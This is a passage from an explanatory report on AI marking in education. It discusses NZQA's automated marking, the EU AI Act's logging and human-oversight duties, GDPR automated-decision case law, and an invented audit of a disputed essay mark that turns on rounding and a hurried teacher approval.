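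The union's objection is about what teachers learn from marking. Teachers who mark external exams say the work deepens their understanding of the standards and of how students respond to questions. The paper describes marking as the way "the profession learns, maintains standards, and ensures fairness". Williamson also lists the loss of assessment expertise among the risks of AI marking.

Teachers' accounts of what they learned are anecdotal, and the loss of 66 contracted markers is small in a national workforce. The larger concern is that automated marking could spread to work that schools have traditionally assessed themselves, which would affect far more teachers. According to the paper, Erica Stanford, the education minister, wants NZQA to be able to use automated marking even for this work by 2028.

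The remaining markers mostly see essays near the pass mark, so they may also learn less and find it harder to judge outstanding or very weak essays. NZQA needs people with this expertise to score essays for training and testing a new model, and to notice when the model's marks start to drift.

Schools could preserve some of this learning by having teachers mark a few dozen essays together each year and argue about where their marks differ. This may teach them more than marking hundreds of essays alone. But it takes paid time, and a school that has just cut its marking costs would have to choose to spend some of the savings on it.

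### The AI Act: high-risk systems, logs and oversight

The European Union's AI Act classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who gets into a school or university, evaluating what students have learned and watching for cheating during tests. Most of the admissions and marking systems described so far would fall into one of the first two groups if an institution in the EU used them.

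The Act makes exceptions for systems that do not materially influence a decision, unless they profile people. For example, software may be exempt if it only prepares material for a person's assessment, or looks for unusual patterns in decisions people have already made. AI that checks finished human marks, which Ofqual encourages, could therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties as long as a person properly reviews what it finds. There might be a case for exempting Zurich's tool as preparatory work, because it arranges and highlights answers but hides its scores. The case for Michigan's filled-in checkboxes would be much weaker, because assistants used them to assign marks.

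The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build them to record relevant events automatically. The schools or universities that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, the Act lists what the logs must contain, including the identity of the people who verified a match, but it has no such list for marking. A comparable rule for exams would require the name of whoever checked the mark.

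The Act also requires human oversight by people who have suitable training and authority, understand the system's limits, are aware of automation bias and can override the output. These rules do not require a person to read every answer. Under them, an exam board could have software mark all its essays while a trained team supervised it, but Ofqual would not allow this. The experiments on reviewers also suggest that people who are free to override a mark don't always notice when it is wrong.

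These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new start date of 2 December 2027 for uses such as education. A university planning around the later date should confirm it in the current consolidated text.

### Data protection: scores that others rely on

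Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a school-leaving exam or losing a university place would probably count as such an effect. The right has exceptions, including for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. When the exception is based on a contract or the person's explicit consent, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

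Article 22 may apply even if a person signs the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

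Suppose a company scores application essays for a university, and admissions staff reject almost everyone who scores below 5 out of 12. By analogy with SCHUFA, the company's score could count as the decision, even though a member of staff signs each rejection. The case concerned credit, so applying it to essays is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the court looked at how much influence the score had rather than at who formally decided. To rebut it, a university would need records of how often staff departed from the score and why.

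Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since amended it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. An English exam board therefore still faces Williamson's open question of how much involvement is enough.

A student may also want to know how the system reached the mark. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could help. For an essay, this might mean showing whether the mark would have risen if the student had addressed a missing criterion. If a language model marked the essay, somebody would have to test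 this on the essay itself.

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional exam and asked for his script. In its 2017 Nowak judgment, the court decided that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data. Candidates can therefore generally ask to see both. They cannot use the right to correct personal data to improve a wrong answer afterwards, but they could use it if, for example, the examiners had mixed up two candidates' scripts.

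A model's stored score and comments on an answer should count as personal data for the same reason as an examiner's comments, although Nowak did not involve AI. But the right of access covers only information that still exists, so if a school copies the mark into a spreadsheet and deletes the model's output, the student can get little more than the spreadsheet entry. British law gives exam candidates a narrower right of access, which excludes their own answers but not examiners' comments.

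### Auditing one disputed mark

An invented case shows which records an auditor would need. A student gets 12 out of 20 for an essay, one mark short of a pass, and asks for an investigation. A language model suggested the mark and a teacher approved it. The exam board has kept the following:

- the essay and the version of the mark scheme in force that day
- the model's exact version and settings
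- the full instructions given to the model
- its raw output, which was a score of 12.5 with a paragraph of reasons
- a log of what the teacher saw and did

The auditor first asks two experienced examiners to mark the essay using the same mark scheme, without seeing any earlier mark. They give it 13 and 14, which suggests that the 12 was slightly too low. The auditor then checks the records to find out why.

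The raw output shows why the half mark is missing. Dong and colleagues point out that the common programming languages Python and R by default round a half to the nearest even number, so 12.5 becomes 12 but 13.5 becomes 14. If the board had always rounded halves up, as people usually expect, the student would have got 13 and passed. Nobody could have discovered this from the mark scheme or the model's paragraph of reasons.

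The log then shows that the teacher saw the 12, not the 12.5, before opening the essay, and approved it unchanged 50 seconds later. The approval was therefore not an independent second opinion, and 50 seconds is very little time to read an essay, though this doesn't prove that the teacher failed to think about it. If the log had recorded only "approved", the auditor would not have known that the teacher saw the mark first or how quickly the approval followed.

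If the model is still available, the auditor can run the essay through it again with the same version and instructions. A new output of 14 would not prove the old one was a mistake, but several reruns would show how much the mark depended on chance. The stored output is still the evidence of what the model originally gave.

England, New Zealand and the EU require different parts of this record. Ofqual's 2024 policy doesn't list the records to keep for AI marking, but an exam board needs the answer and the mark scheme to review a mark. New Zealand's Public Records Act requires public bodies such as NZQA to keep full and accurate records of their work, but doesn't specify what this means for an AI mark. The EU column assumes that the high-risk duties already apply.

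| Record | England | New Zealand | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and mark scheme | Needed for a review | General duty to keep records | Candidate can request the answer; no specific rule on the mark scheme |
| Model version and settings | No specific rule in the 2024 policy | General duty | Provider must document the system and its versions |
| Instructions to the model | No specific rule in the 2024 policy | General duty | Covered if part of the provider's system; unclear if a teacher wrote them |
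| Raw output | No specific rule in the 2024 policy | General duty | System must log relevant events; candidate can request stored output |
| What the person saw and changed | Human judgement required, but no specific log | General duty | Human oversight required, but no specific log |

The last row is the weakest in all three places, although England and the EU rely on the person's role to make AI marking acceptable. New Zealand students who take the test digitally can see their answers afterwards, and those who fail get a report on each outcome. The returned answers do not include markers' comments, so a student cannot tell from them whether a person marked the essay.

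Once the auditor has found the rounding problem, the board has to look for other students with the same raw score. If it stored the raw scores, it can quickly search for every 12.5. If it kept only final marks, it can't distinguish those students from the ones whose raw score was 12, and would have to re-mark them all. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short. If a board scores an essay in June and deletes the log in December, the raw score won't be available to a student whose appeal reaches its last stage in January.
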